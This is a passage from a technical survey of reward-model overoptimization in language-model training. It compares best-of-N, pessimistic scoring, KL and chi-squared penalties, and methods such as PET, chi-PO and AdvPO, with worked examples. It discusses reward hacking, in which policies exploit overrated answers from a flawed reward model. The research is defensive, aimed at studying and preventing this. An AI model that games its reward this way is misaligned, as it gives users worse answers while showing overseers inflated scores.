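With OASST, best-of-N did worse than returning a random answer, and pessimism prevented this. With ArmoRM, best-of-N answered about 7% more GSM8K questions correctly than the pessimistic method, a difference well beyond the standard errors.

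The same pattern holds for all four reference policies. InferenceTimePessimism was ahead in 20 of 22 comparisons with OASST and Gemma-RM, the reward models that gave the smaller improvements, but in only 8 of 22 with Llama-RM and ArmoRM. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but the pattern fits the earlier results with ensembles, where the minimum rule fell further behind averaging as the reward models grew larger.

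On one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, ArmoRM scored a correct answer above every wrong one. With enough draws, best-of-N would therefore always answer this question correctly, while pessimism could only shift probability toward answers with lower scores. The researchers acknowledge that their algorithm may be too conservative when the reward model already underrates answers by a wide margin.

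The loss on GSM8K is odd, because the algorithm should behave much like best-of-N when γ is close to zero. The smallest γ tested was probably still too large for a reward model as good as ArmoRM.

The comparison also favors pessimism because it uses the best γ but a fixed, very large N. Huang and colleagues found that the two methods perform about equally well on these right-or-wrong questions when N is well chosen. They suggest that a finer measure, such as whether each step of a proof is valid, could reveal a difference between them.

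Pessimism here mainly protects against the harm from drawing too many answers, which is useful because the right N differs between prompts and the developer may not know it. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy with InferenceTimePessimism hardly fell as N grew, over a fairly wide range of γ, although avoiding overoptimization entirely usually required tuning γ. They also tested the methods on 128 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, with a language model as the judge, but the results were too noisy to tell the methods apart.

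### Is the algorithm too conservative?

Yu and colleagues call this algorithm "overly conservative in practice". They argue that it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them, and so rejects some slightly unusual answers that are in fact better. Block, one of the algorithm's designers, is an author of both papers.

InferenceTimePessimism weights answers only by their scores, so a sound proof and a flawed one that looks sound get the same weight if their scores are equal.

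Yu and colleagues compared caution with InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K and report that caution resisted overoptimization better. Adding caution to InferenceTimePessimism made it about as stable as caution alone. This comparison is weaker evidence that pessimism rejects good answers, because a method can also trail by accepting bad ones, and we can't tell which happened from accuracy.

In this test, InferenceTimePessimism may have trailed because it relied too heavily on the reward model and accepted bad answers. This is at least as likely as its having been too conservative. OASST often gave long, badly formatted answers high scores and short, correct ones low scores. InferenceTimePessimism uses only those scores, whereas caution adds separate information about what typical answers look like.

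*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) independently compared best-of-N with the pessimistic method, using the same four reward models and up to 1,024 draws. Best-of-N overoptimized as N grew. The pessimistic method did not, but its accuracy soon stopped rising, and Hsu and colleagues conclude that it misses gains when the proxy is reliable. Their own method, which adjusts the degree of pessimism to each prompt, reached a higher peak accuracy.

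However, their formula for the pessimistic method leaves out the threshold t and weights each answer in proportion to its score. In the earlier example with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the formula's probability of returning the best answer is always 40%, the same as the full algorithm's at γ = 0.5.

Without the threshold, no setting makes the method greedier. Its average score quickly approaches 0.60 as N grows and then stays there, so the early leveling off follows from the formula. If the experiments used the formula as written, they show that one very pessimistic rule is too pessimistic, but not that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative with a well-chosen γ. The clearest evidence that it is too conservative is still Huang and colleagues' own result with ArmoRM.

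### When the right answer is the rare one

Hsu and colleagues also analyze when pessimism should lose, and their answer is when high scores are rare. A rule that raises an answer's probability only in proportion to its score cannot make a rare answer common. Suppose the reference policy finds a proof with a score of 1.0 once in 1,000 tries, and everything else it writes scores 0.5. These rules return the proof with the following probabilities:

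| Rule | Probability of the proof |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% |
| Weight proportional to the score | 0.2% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, γ = 0.005 | 10% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, γ = 0.0005 | 100% |
| Weight proportional to exp(score / 0.05) | 96% |

The third row shows how much a moderate γ can reduce true performance, and the fourth shows that a small enough γ avoids the loss. But if the score of 1.0 is a mistake, the same two rows show the chance of returning a bad answer. Hsu and colleagues estimate from the scores how rare high scores are, and apply less pessimism when high scores are rarer. The estimate is the same for an isolated success and an isolated exploit, since each is a single high score among many ordinary ones. They also warn that the estimate can be unreliable with fewer than 50 draws.

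Nobody seems to have tested pessimistic scoring on programming or design problems chosen because their best solutions are unusual. The closest evidence comes from majority voting, in which a language model answers the same question many times and returns its most common final answer. Voting uses no reward model, but like caution with a share of 1.0, it picks what is typical.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured how often majority voting misses a correct answer that the model gave at least once. Three models answered 150 questions 16 times each. The majority was right in 78.4% of cases, while at least one of the 16 answers was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 about 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%).

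The 9.3-point gap is regret against the best available candidate, so it is an upper limit on what a better choice could recover. A real method would recover less because it would also replace some correct majority answers with wrong ones. Still, correct answers are in the minority often enough that a rule favoring typical answers can lose accuracy.

More draws do not help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. As *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves, the chance that voting picks the correct answer then goes to zero as the number of draws grows. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a bound on how fast this happens. If the correct answer has probability p and some wrong answer has a higher probability q, then after N draws

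chance that the vote is correct < exp(−N(√q − √p)²)

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the bound is 67% for 16 draws, 8% for 100 and practically zero for 512. But with just 16 draws, the chance that at least one answer is correct is above 99%. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) addresses this problem by training a model to read all the solutions and write a final answer, instead of counting votes.

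These results apply only partly to caution, because voting judges how typical a solution is by its final answer, while caution uses features of the whole text. Voting therefore rejects a rare correct number even if the working behind it is conventional. Caution could accept that solution but reject a correct one that reaches the most common number by an unusual method. If a test checks only the final number, rejecting the unusual solution doesn't lower the score as long as another candidate reaches the same number. But for a proof or a program, where the method is part of what the user wants, rejecting an unusual one could lower the true reward.

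## What happens when pessimism is added to a KL penalty?

Policy training usually includes a KL penalty toward the reference policy, which discourages answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Reward models tend to disagree about many of the same answers, so adding a pessimistic score to the KL penalty may penalize a good but unfamiliar answer twice.

### The double charge

With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

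average r(y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where r(y) is the score the developer trains on. The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for r and substituting the result turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π, π*). Only the second term depends on π, and the divergence in it is zero when π equals π*. For two answers a and b to the same prompt, it follows that

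π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives answer A 100 times less often than answer B. With the KL penalty alone, A's reward must exceed B's by β ln 100 = 0.46 for the two to become equally likely. If r is replaced with the variance-penalized score m − λσ², where λ = 1/(2β) = 5, and σ is 0.2 for A and zero for B, then A's average score m must exceed B's by a further 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. If it exceeds B's by only 0.46, the variance penalty lowers A's probability from 50% to 12%.

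The KL penalty depends on how rare an answer is under the reference policy, while the pessimism penalty depends on the reward models' uncertainty, which depends mostly on their training data. If that data came from other language models, an answer can be rare under the reference policy but common in the data, and then only the KL penalty applies. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, however, the reward models were trained on answers that the policy itself had generated. An answer that is rare for the policy is then also rare in the data, so both penalties apply.

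A weak KL penalty also magnifies the effect of any pessimism in the score. The essays and dialogues in the earlier example had average scores of 1.0 and 1.5 and spreads of 0.2 and 1.0. If the reference policy writes 100 essays for every 3 dialogues and β = 0.1, a policy trained without pessimism writes a dialogue 82% of the time. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 still leaves the dialogue ahead, by 1.00 to 0.98, so best-of-N would return a dialogue whenever the candidates included both. But the trained policy would write dialogues only 3.5% of the time, because the smaller lead no longer makes up for their rarity under the reference policy. A λ that does no harm in best-of-N can therefore reduce true performance in policy training.

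### Setting λ from the KL weight

Hahami and colleagues propose that β should also determine the degree of pessimism. Let p be the distribution of an answer's possible rewards, such as the scores of an ensemble with equal weight on each. An imagined adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the divergence between them:

effective reward = lowest value, over all Q, of [average r under Q + β · KL(Q, p)]

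This is the policy problem above with the sign of the reward reversed, so the same algebra solves it. The adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which gives

effective reward = −β · log( average, over p, of exp(−r / β) )

The result is the soft minimum from the first section, with τ = β. For answer A, which scored 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 0.2, the adversary raises the weight on the lowest score from 20% to 52% at β = 1 and to nearly 100% at β = 0.1.

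The derivation also shows why the average, the minimum rule and the variance penalty are special cases:

- When β is very large, any change to p costs the adversary too much. Q stays at p, and the effective reward is the average.
- When β is close to zero, the lowest score dominates. With k models, the effective reward lies between the lowest score and that score plus β ln k, so it approaches the minimum rule.
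- When p is normal with mean m and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) equals exp(−m/β + σ²/(2β²)). The effective reward is then exactly m − σ²/(2β), a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

For other distributions, the full formula has more terms after the variance penalty, and the next one depends on skewness. The earlier answer with scores of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.6 has the same average and variance as A. At β = 1, the variance penalty gives both answers 1.20, while the full formula gives A 1.16 and the other answer 1.25. The full formula therefore gives a higher score to an answer that one model may have overrated than to an answer that one model may have underrated.

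The normal approximation can fall below the lowest score in the ensemble, as it did for A in the first section. This is possible because a normal distribution has no lowest value, so the adversary can put weight on rewards that no model gave. For A, this happens once β drops below about 0.17. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal version as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores reveal little about the shape of p. A simple precaution would be to use the lowest score whenever the approximation falls below it.

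Tying λ to β means that a weaker KL penalty brings more pessimism about scores. The next table gives the reward lead that an answer needs if it is 100 times rarer than its rival and has σ = 0.2:

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Charge for rarity | Charge for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
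| 0.5 | 1 | 2.30 | 0.04 | 2.34 |

For an answer K times rarer than its rival, the total is at least σ√(2 ln K), which is 0.61 here. So a developer who relaxes the KL penalty to allow rare answers will gain little if the reward estimates for those answers are uncertain.

Linking the two weights makes some sense, since a policy that is free to move far has more chances to find overrated answers, but the mathematics does not require it. Hahami and colleagues write that the weights play distinct roles and that they tie them "for simplicity". They also mention using cβ for the adversary, with c set by the desired degree of pessimism, but they ran no experiments that could show which c works. The tied value can be extreme. Coste and colleagues needed a KL weight of only 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 used in the comparison reported earlier.

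A KL penalty does not by itself imply pessimism. If a developer wants the highest expected true reward minus the KL penalty, and p is a calibrated posterior, the right score is the average, because expected reward depends only on the mean of p. Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic formula, β · log(average of exp(r/β)), by treating the choice of policy as Bayesian inference. Under that formula, the rare answer in the example gets a bonus of 0.20 and needs a lead of only 0.26. The case for pessimism has to rest on other grounds, mainly the worry that optimization will exploit the reward models' mistakes.

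### One penalty or both

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tested each penalty alone and both together. Their method, PET, makes a single reward model pessimistic instead of combining several:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on recorded preferences.
2. Draw 64 answers to a prompt and take the one that the reward model scores highest. Adjust the reward model to lower this answer's score relative to the reference policy's answers, while still fitting the recorded preferences. Repeat this with the adjusted model.
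3. Train a policy on the resulting scores.

Step 2 lowers the score of the highest-scoring answer, good or bad. The recorded preferences limit how far the score can fall, but they do little to limit the drop for a good answer that is unlike anything in the data.

Models with 1 billion parameters summarized Reddit posts, and a 32-billion-parameter language model then compared each summary with one written by a person. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy won and its KL divergence from the reference policy.

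| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL | Win rate without KL penalty | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0 | 11.6 | 40.8 | 114.0 |
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 192.6 |

The KL penalty was clearly necessary with the ordinary reward model. With the pessimistic one, adding it lowered performance by 4.8 points, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the combination is too pessimistic. But pessimism alone beat the KL penalty alone by only 0.6 points, so the experiment is stronger evidence for using only one penalty than for choosing pessimism.

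Even the 4.8-point loss from combining the penalties is uncertain. The table has no error bars, but every win rate in it is a multiple of 0.2 points, as it would be with 500 comparisons. If there were 500, each win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the loss is only about one and a half times its standard error. The table also compares only a single KL weight with none at all. A weaker penalty might have reduced performance less, as it did for Coste and colleagues, whose pessimistic ensembles still overoptimized in PPO without a small KL penalty.

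Other results in the paper are more favorable to PET. In direct comparisons with six other methods, including ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, its policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET without a KL penalty scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the KL penalty alone. The true reward on this task is known exactly, because the model that measured positive sentiment also supplied the training preferences. But this reward measures only sentiment, so a policy could write worse without losing any reward.

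The most surprising number is the KL divergence of 114. A policy's coverage coefficient C is at least exp(KL), so C is too large here for the guarantees that depend on it to be useful. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers only policies that pick the best of n answers, whose divergence is about 3.2 at n = 64. Yet the policy with a divergence of 114 wrote summaries about as good as those of the policy that stayed close.

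Part of the explanation may be that KL divergence depends on exact wording. Suppose a policy always writes the same 60-token summary of a post, and the reference policy gave each of those tokens a probability of 30%. The divergence is then 60 × ln(1/0.3), or about 72, even though every word is an ordinary choice. A policy can therefore reach a high KL either by writing something strange or by settling on one phrasing of a familiar answer. A KL penalty penalizes both, although a reward model may be reliable on the familiar answer.

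A later version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, keeps the claim that the KL penalty is unnecessary. It adds that the ordinary reward model is biased toward long answers, while PET's shows little of this bias. Unlike a penalty on disagreement between reward models, PET can in principle reduce a bias that they all share, because it lowers the scores of whatever answers optimization selects.

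### Why chi-squared follows reward error more closely

Under a new policy π, the reward model's error on each answer counts π/π_ref times as much as under the reference policy. The earlier bound on the average error, √(Cε²), therefore rises with the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2, but has no comparable relationship to the KL divergence.

Suppose the reference policy gives an answer once in a million tries. A new policy gives it 10% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is only 1.06, which is less than for best-of-16. But C is about 10,000, so with ε = 0.02 the average error could be as large as 2, which is twice the range if rewards run from 0 to 1.

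The difference can decide whether a penalty blocks an exploit without also blocking a good answer. Imagine a prompt with three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers make up 93.65% of the reference policy's output and have a proxy reward and a true reward of 0. A good answer makes up 6.25% and has a reward of 0.3 on both. An overrated answer makes up the last 0.1%, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The best policies under each penalty are:

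| Penalty | Ordinary | Good | Overrated | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 4% | 5% | 91% | 0.02 |
| KL, β = 0.17 | 56% | 22% | 22% | 0.07 |
| KL, β = 0.3 | 83% | 15% | 2% | 0.04 |
| Chi-squared, γ = 0.002 | 0% | 64% | 36% | 0.19 |
| Chi-squared, γ = 0.02 | 1% | 94% | 5% | 0.28 |
| Chi-squared, γ = 0.1 | 75% | 24% | 1% | 0.07 |

No β raises the good answer's probability much above 22%. A KL penalty strong enough to suppress the overrated answer also keeps the policy giving ordinary answers. A moderate chi-squared penalty can limit the overrated answer to 5% and still make the good answer about 15 times as likely.

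The example assumes that the high score is false. If the answer that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 tries were truly worth 1, the KL penalty with β = 0.1 would yield a true reward of 0.93, and the chi-squared penalty with γ = 0.02 would yield only 0.33. The chi-squared penalty protects better against errors on very rare answers because it holds down their probability more, so it also loses more true reward when a very rare answer is excellent.

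Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove how much KL and chi-squared penalties can differ in the worst case. If rewards run from 0 to R_max, the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β can make an answer up to about exp(R_max/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Their chi-squared version, with weight γ, limits the factor to about 1 + R_max/γ. With R_max = 1 and both weights at 0.05, the limits are about 485 million and 21. They also construct a problem in which regret shrinks only as 1/log n with a KL penalty, even with the best β, but as 1/√n with a chi-squared penalty, where n is the number of recorded comparisons. Ignoring constants, the regret after 10,000 comparisons is about 0.11 with the KL penalty and 0.01 with the chi-squared penalty.

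Their practical method, χPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on recorded preferences without a separate reward model. DPO solves the formula for π* for r, drops a constant, and uses the result, β · log(π/π_ref), as the reward. χPO adds the ratio π/π_ref to the logarithm, which amounts to using equally weighted chi-squared and KL penalties. The chi-squared penalty supplies the pessimism, while the KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, as is required to substitute an expression in π for the reward. The KL penalty adds little extra restraint on rare answers.

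Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with three runs per setting. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors.

| Weight | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

In the first row, at DPO's usual setting, χPO and DPO are indistinguishable. χPO does better when the penalty is too weak or the training too long, so it mostly protects against poor tuning. Xu and colleagues tested their own implementation of χPO and also found almost no difference from DPO on summaries (39.2 and 38.8). On the film reviews, where a high reward could not be the judge's mistake, χPO scored 92.8 and DPO 95.0. The extra pessimism may have lowered χPO's score slightly, but the results have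 no error bars.

### Penalizing only unsupported answers

Another way to avoid the double penalty is to penalize only text outside the reward model's training data, rather than distance from the reference policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward model both to score answers and to predict the next token in its own training data. A token is unsupported if, given the text so far, it would not occur in those data. A language model rarely gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice identifying unsupported tokens requires a probability cutoff.

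During policy training, the method assigns every unsupported token the lowest possible value (expected future reward). This affects the value of a supported token only if unsupported tokens might follow it. Once the policy stops producing unsupported tokens, the values of supported tokens are the same as they would be without any penalty. In theory, the method therefore converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

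In the earlier example, the answer that is 100 times rarer would receive no penalty for its rarity or for disagreement over its score if every token in it were supported. A single unsupported token would rule it out, however high its score. The results therefore depend heavily on the cutoff for support. If three training examples are enough for dialogues to count as supported, the policy will optimize their scores without any penalty for how little data those scores are based on.

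Dai and colleagues checked whether support predicts reward error by comparing answers from training with the initial model's answers to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model about which answer was better 75.9% of the time when the answers were supported, but only 58.1% of the time when they were not. The lower rate is still better than chance, so treating all unsupported answers as worthless discards some information. The figures do not show how many of the unsupported answers were good.

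The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with proxies of three sizes, up to 2.7 billion parameters. The new method reached the highest gold reward with each proxy. Most alternatives overoptimized, including the minimum rule and the variance penalty with four reward models. The KL penalty began to fail at smaller divergences than the new method. This fits the idea that distance from the reference policy poorly predicts where the reward model is reliable, but the usual caution about gold models applies. Dai and colleagues note that a prompt unlike any in the reward data may have no supported answer.

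Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) also object that a KL penalty on tokens restricts the policy too much in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They train the reward model to discard information that does not help predict preferences, then measure distance in its internal features instead. In their experiments, answers that exploited the reward model lay far from those of the initial model, while normal answers stayed close. A penalty on this distance should not lower a policy's reward merely for settling on one phrasing, but it would still lower the reward for a good answer whose features are unusual.

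### Recipes that drop the KL penalty

Some recent training recipes omit the KL penalty, mostly because they don't use a learned reward. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training language models to reason at length, removes the penalty on the grounds that such models need to move far from their starting point. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. *BFS-PO* (2026) uses the same objective in its experiments. A reliable check of the answer leaves much less reward error for a KL penalty to guard against.

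According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), developers still commonly add a KL penalty when the reward comes from an answer checker or a program's tests. The penalty remains standard with a learned reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason, that the policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

A KL penalty does not always prevent training from collapsing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on rewards based on their own certainty, without checking their answers. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 slowed the collapse but did not stop it.

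Developers can also relax the KL penalty in stages. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that dividing β by the number of the training round worked better than keeping it fixed. Periodically replacing the reference policy with the current policy worked better still, although in theory both approaches lead to the same policy. Replacing the reference policy also removes the penalty for rarity once an answer has become common. In the example with β = 0.1, the rare answer needs a reward lead of 0.46 to become as likely as the common one in the first round, but needs no lead to remain as likely in the second. Any penalty for uncertainty would remain until the reward models had learned from new judgments.

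Pessimism about rewards cannot fully replace a KL penalty, because the penalty also preserves abilities that the reward does not measure. *APO* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text, with and without a KL penalty. The models trained without it did better on reasoning at most points in training, but consistently worse on general benchmarks. A pessimistic reward model would not have prevented that loss if the answers it scored were good. Xu and colleagues tested their policies only on the tasks used in training, so their results cannot show whether a policy with a KL divergence of 114 had lost other skills.

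## How much pessimism should one choose?

A developer who uses a pessimistic score, alone or with a KL penalty, has to decide how strong the pessimism should be. They can test several strengths against the true reward, calculate one from theory, or choose an acceptable chance of error and derive the strength from it. All three methods need information that is hard to get.

### Testing several values

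The most direct method is to try several values of λ and keep the one with the highest average true reward, V(λ). This works even if the uncertainty estimates are poor. For instance, if an ensemble's variance estimates are half the real variance, the best λ will be twice as large. Hahami and colleagues suggest that freely tuned values of λ may be compensating for miscalibration in this way.

Testing requires true rewards for new answers, from human raters or an answer checker. Suppose two values of λ differ by 0.015 in average true reward, as in the earlier 100-prompt example, and the difference on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.15. The gap then reaches two standard errors at 400 prompts, and a gap half as large requires 1,600. Testing is harder for policy training, because each λ needs its own training run and adding prompts can't average out the differences between runs.

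Some researchers avoid this cost by using a proxy. Zhang and colleagues chose the size of their reward model's confidence region from four candidates, partly by the average reward on validation prompts. That reward apparently came from the same reward model they were optimizing against. This kind of score can't reveal overoptimization, and it tends to favor too little pessimism because a less restrained policy usually gets a higher proxy reward. They therefore also required the uncertainty of the policy's answers to level off late in training. This second check guards against exploits, but it doesn't show whether pessimism has excluded good answers.

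A λ that works in one setting may also fail in another. Buckman and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 0.25 through a small manual search on two Breakout data sets, then used it in all four games. They did not tune it on Freeway, where pessimism did far worse than plain learning, so a weaker penalty might have done better there. The results of Yan and colleagues hint that the best λ may also change during training.

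### Formulas from theory

There are theoretical formulas for the right amount of pessimism, but developers rarely know the inputs. The best γ for InferenceTimePessimism, ε/√C, depends on the reward model's error and on how rare good answers are. The formula λ = 1/(2β) requires only the KL weight, but it assumes calibrated, normally distributed uncertainty. Buckman and colleagues also had a formula, but they folded all its constants into a weight they tuned by hand.

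Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive a weight η on fitting the recorded data, where a larger η means less pessimism. For a given range of rewards, the best η is proportional to

(N / d)^(2/3)

N is the number of recorded examples, and d measures how flexible the set of possible policies and value functions is. For a large neural network, d is hard to determine, and the formula also leaves out a constant factor. In their experiments, they chose η by testing policies in a simulator.

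Formulas like these are more useful for adjusting a value that has already worked than for choosing one from scratch. If the reward model's error halves and C stays the same, γ should halve. With eight times as much data, η should be four times as large. However, the formulas minimize an upper bound on regret, so they give the amount of pessimism suited to the worst case the theory allows, and an ordinary problem may need less.

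### Choosing a confidence level

A developer can instead choose δ, the acceptable probability that the true reward falls below the pessimistic score. If the uncertainty is normal with a known standard deviation σ, a 95% bound (δ = 0.05) subtracts 1.64σ and a 99% bound subtracts 2.33σ. Zhang and colleagues note that a very small δ makes the method too pessimistic, while a large δ may leave the true reward outside the confidence region. They found δ hard to set in advance, so they tuned the size of the region instead.

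The confidence level of the minimum rule depends on the number of models. Suppose the true reward behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the k scores. It is then equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the ranking, so the lowest score is a lower bound on it with probability k/(k + 1). That probability is 83% with five models, 91% with ten, and 95% with 19. The calculation fails if the models share an error.

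Bounds based on the variance are unreliable when the ensemble is small. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. If the true variance is 0.5, typical estimates run from 0.15 to 0.85, and a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 runs from 0.07 to 0.43. Among equally uncertain answers, the penalty then favors those whose estimated variance happens to be low. Reducing the relative error to 20% would take 51 models.

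A valid bound has to allow for this. If the five scores and the true reward all come from one normal distribution, a 95% bound subtracts 2.34 estimated standard deviations instead of 1.64. For answer A, which has an average score of 1.4 and an estimated standard deviation of 0.71, this lowers the bound from 0.24 to −0.25. The extra 0.49 is subtracted because the average and σ are both estimated from only five scores, and most of it is due to σ. Hahami and colleagues point to a Bayesian treatment of a single reward model's last layer as an alternative. This gives a variance directly and avoids the noise of a small sample, but the variance can still be wrong.

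Labels can show whether a bound is calibrated, but an overall failure rate can be misleading. Suppose a developer labels 970 essays, of which 3% fall below their 95% bounds, and 30 dialogues, of which 60% do. The overall rate is 4.7%, close to the intended 5%, even though the bounds fail for most dialogues. It would be just as easy to miss bounds that are far too low for dialogues, which lead to good ones being rejected.

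Choosing among many answers makes the problem harder. If each of 16 bounds has an independent 5% chance of failing, at least one fails 56% of the time, and the rule may pick an answer whose bound failed. To keep the chance of any failure at 5%, each bound must hold with about 99.7% probability, which means subtracting 2.7σ.

### Judging the policy as a whole

A developer can also change what the pessimism applies to, which may give the same protection with a smaller discount. AdvPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, looks for the worst plausible reward function for the whole policy. With the features e, the matrix M and the factor b from the earlier uncertainty formula, the two penalties are:

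- Per-answer penalty = average of b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)
- Whole-policy penalty = b · √(ēᵀ M⁻¹ ē), where ē is the average of e over the policy's answers

The whole-policy penalty is never larger than the per-answer penalty, because the length of an average vector cannot exceed the average length of the vectors. In the earlier example with 100 essays and 3 dialogues, a policy that writes half of each has a per-answer penalty of 0.60 and a whole-policy penalty of 0.51. A policy that writes only dialogues has a penalty of 1.0 under both. The reduction comes from mixing answers whose errors partly cancel, so a policy that produces only one unfamiliar kind of answer gets no reduction.

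The full method also subtracts the average features of a set of reference answers, such as good answers written by people. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is less conservative than a per-answer penalty, but the per-answer penalty in their proof also subtracts the reference features, which the usual one does not. If the reference answers are all essays, AdvPO penalizes the dialogue-only policy by 1.02, slightly more than the usual penalty of 1.0. The proof also assumes the same b for both methods, but a developer could make a per-answer penalty milder by giving it a smaller weight.

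The experiments do not settle whether judging the whole policy helps. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons AdvPO won minus the percentage it lost, on 200 assistant prompts and 100 summaries.

| Opponent | What AdvPO adds | Assistant | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with reference answers | Pessimism | +10.5 | +16 |
| Per-answer penalty | Whole-policy pessimism and reference answers | +11.5 | +37 |
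| AdvPO without reference answers | Reference answers | +6 | +57 |

On summaries, AdvPO beat its own version without reference answers by more than it beat the per-answer penalty. The reference answers may therefore explain AdvPO's whole advantage over the per-answer penalty, and whole-policy pessimism alone may have done worse than that penalty. Zhang and colleagues did not compare those two directly. The first row separates the effect of pessimism from that of the reference answers, but both leads in that row are smaller than two standard errors.

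### Judging the gain over the reference policy

Comparing a policy with a baseline can reduce pessimism in another way. Cheng and colleagues distinguish absolute pessimism, which maximizes a policy's lowest plausible value, from relative pessimism, which maximizes its lowest plausible gain over the policy that produced the data. Suppose two reward functions both fit the data:

| Policy | Value under reward function 1 | Value under reward function 2 | Lowest value | Lowest gain |
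|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Improved | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Predictable | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.35 |

Absolute pessimism picks the predictable policy, which is 0.35 worse than the reference policy if the second reward function is right. Relative pessimism picks the improved policy, which is 0.20 better than the reference policy under either reward function. The uncertainty about the improved policy is large, but the reference policy shares all of it, so it doesn't affect whether the improved policy is better than the reference policy.

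The ATAC algorithm trains two networks against each other. The first is a value function, trained to fit the data while making the new policy look as bad as possible compared with the old one. The second is the new policy, trained to improve its worst-case gain over the old one. Because the old policy's gain over itself is always zero, the best worst-case gain cannot be negative. In theory, with unlimited data and networks that can represent both the old policy and the true values, the new policy is therefore no worse than the old one for any η ≥ 0. At η = 0 the method ignores the rewards and roughly imitates the old policy, so a developer can start there and raise η gradually while testing.

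On one simulated robot task, ATAC improved on the old policy for values of η from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism worked only in a narrow range. With η tuned separately for each method, relative pessimism gave the higher final score on 17 of 24 data sets and the lower score on five. Most of the practical advantage of relative pessimism may therefore come from being easier to tune safely.

But ATAC fell far below the old policy on all eight data sets built from human demonstrations. On one of them, the demonstrations scored 207.8, ATAC 53.1 and plain imitation 34.4. The network probably couldn't reproduce what the people had done, which breaks an assumption of the proof. This should be less of a problem for language models, since policy training starts from the reference policy.

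With a reward model ensemble, a developer could apply the same idea by subtracting each model's average score for the reference policy's answers to the prompt from its score for the answer being judged, then taking the minimum across the models. This would also remove the models' arbitrary zero points. It would not help when an answer is unfamiliar and the reference answers do not share its uncertainty.

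Banerjee and colleagues also use the reference policy as their baseline. In a simulated choice among three options, accounting for the known variances reduced the chance of doing worse than the reference policy from 39% to 0.15%. They acknowledge that the ordinary policy, which ignores the variances, may earn more when the reward estimates are accurate.

### Minimizing the largest regret

Maximizing the lowest value ignores what a cautious choice gives up. Another criterion, minimax regret, finds each answer's largest possible shortfall from the best available answer and picks the answer for which this is smallest. Suppose an essay is worth 1.0 whatever the user wants, while the value of a dialogue depends on whether dialogues suit the user:

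| Answer | Dialogues suit the user | Dialogues do not suit the user | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dialogue | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

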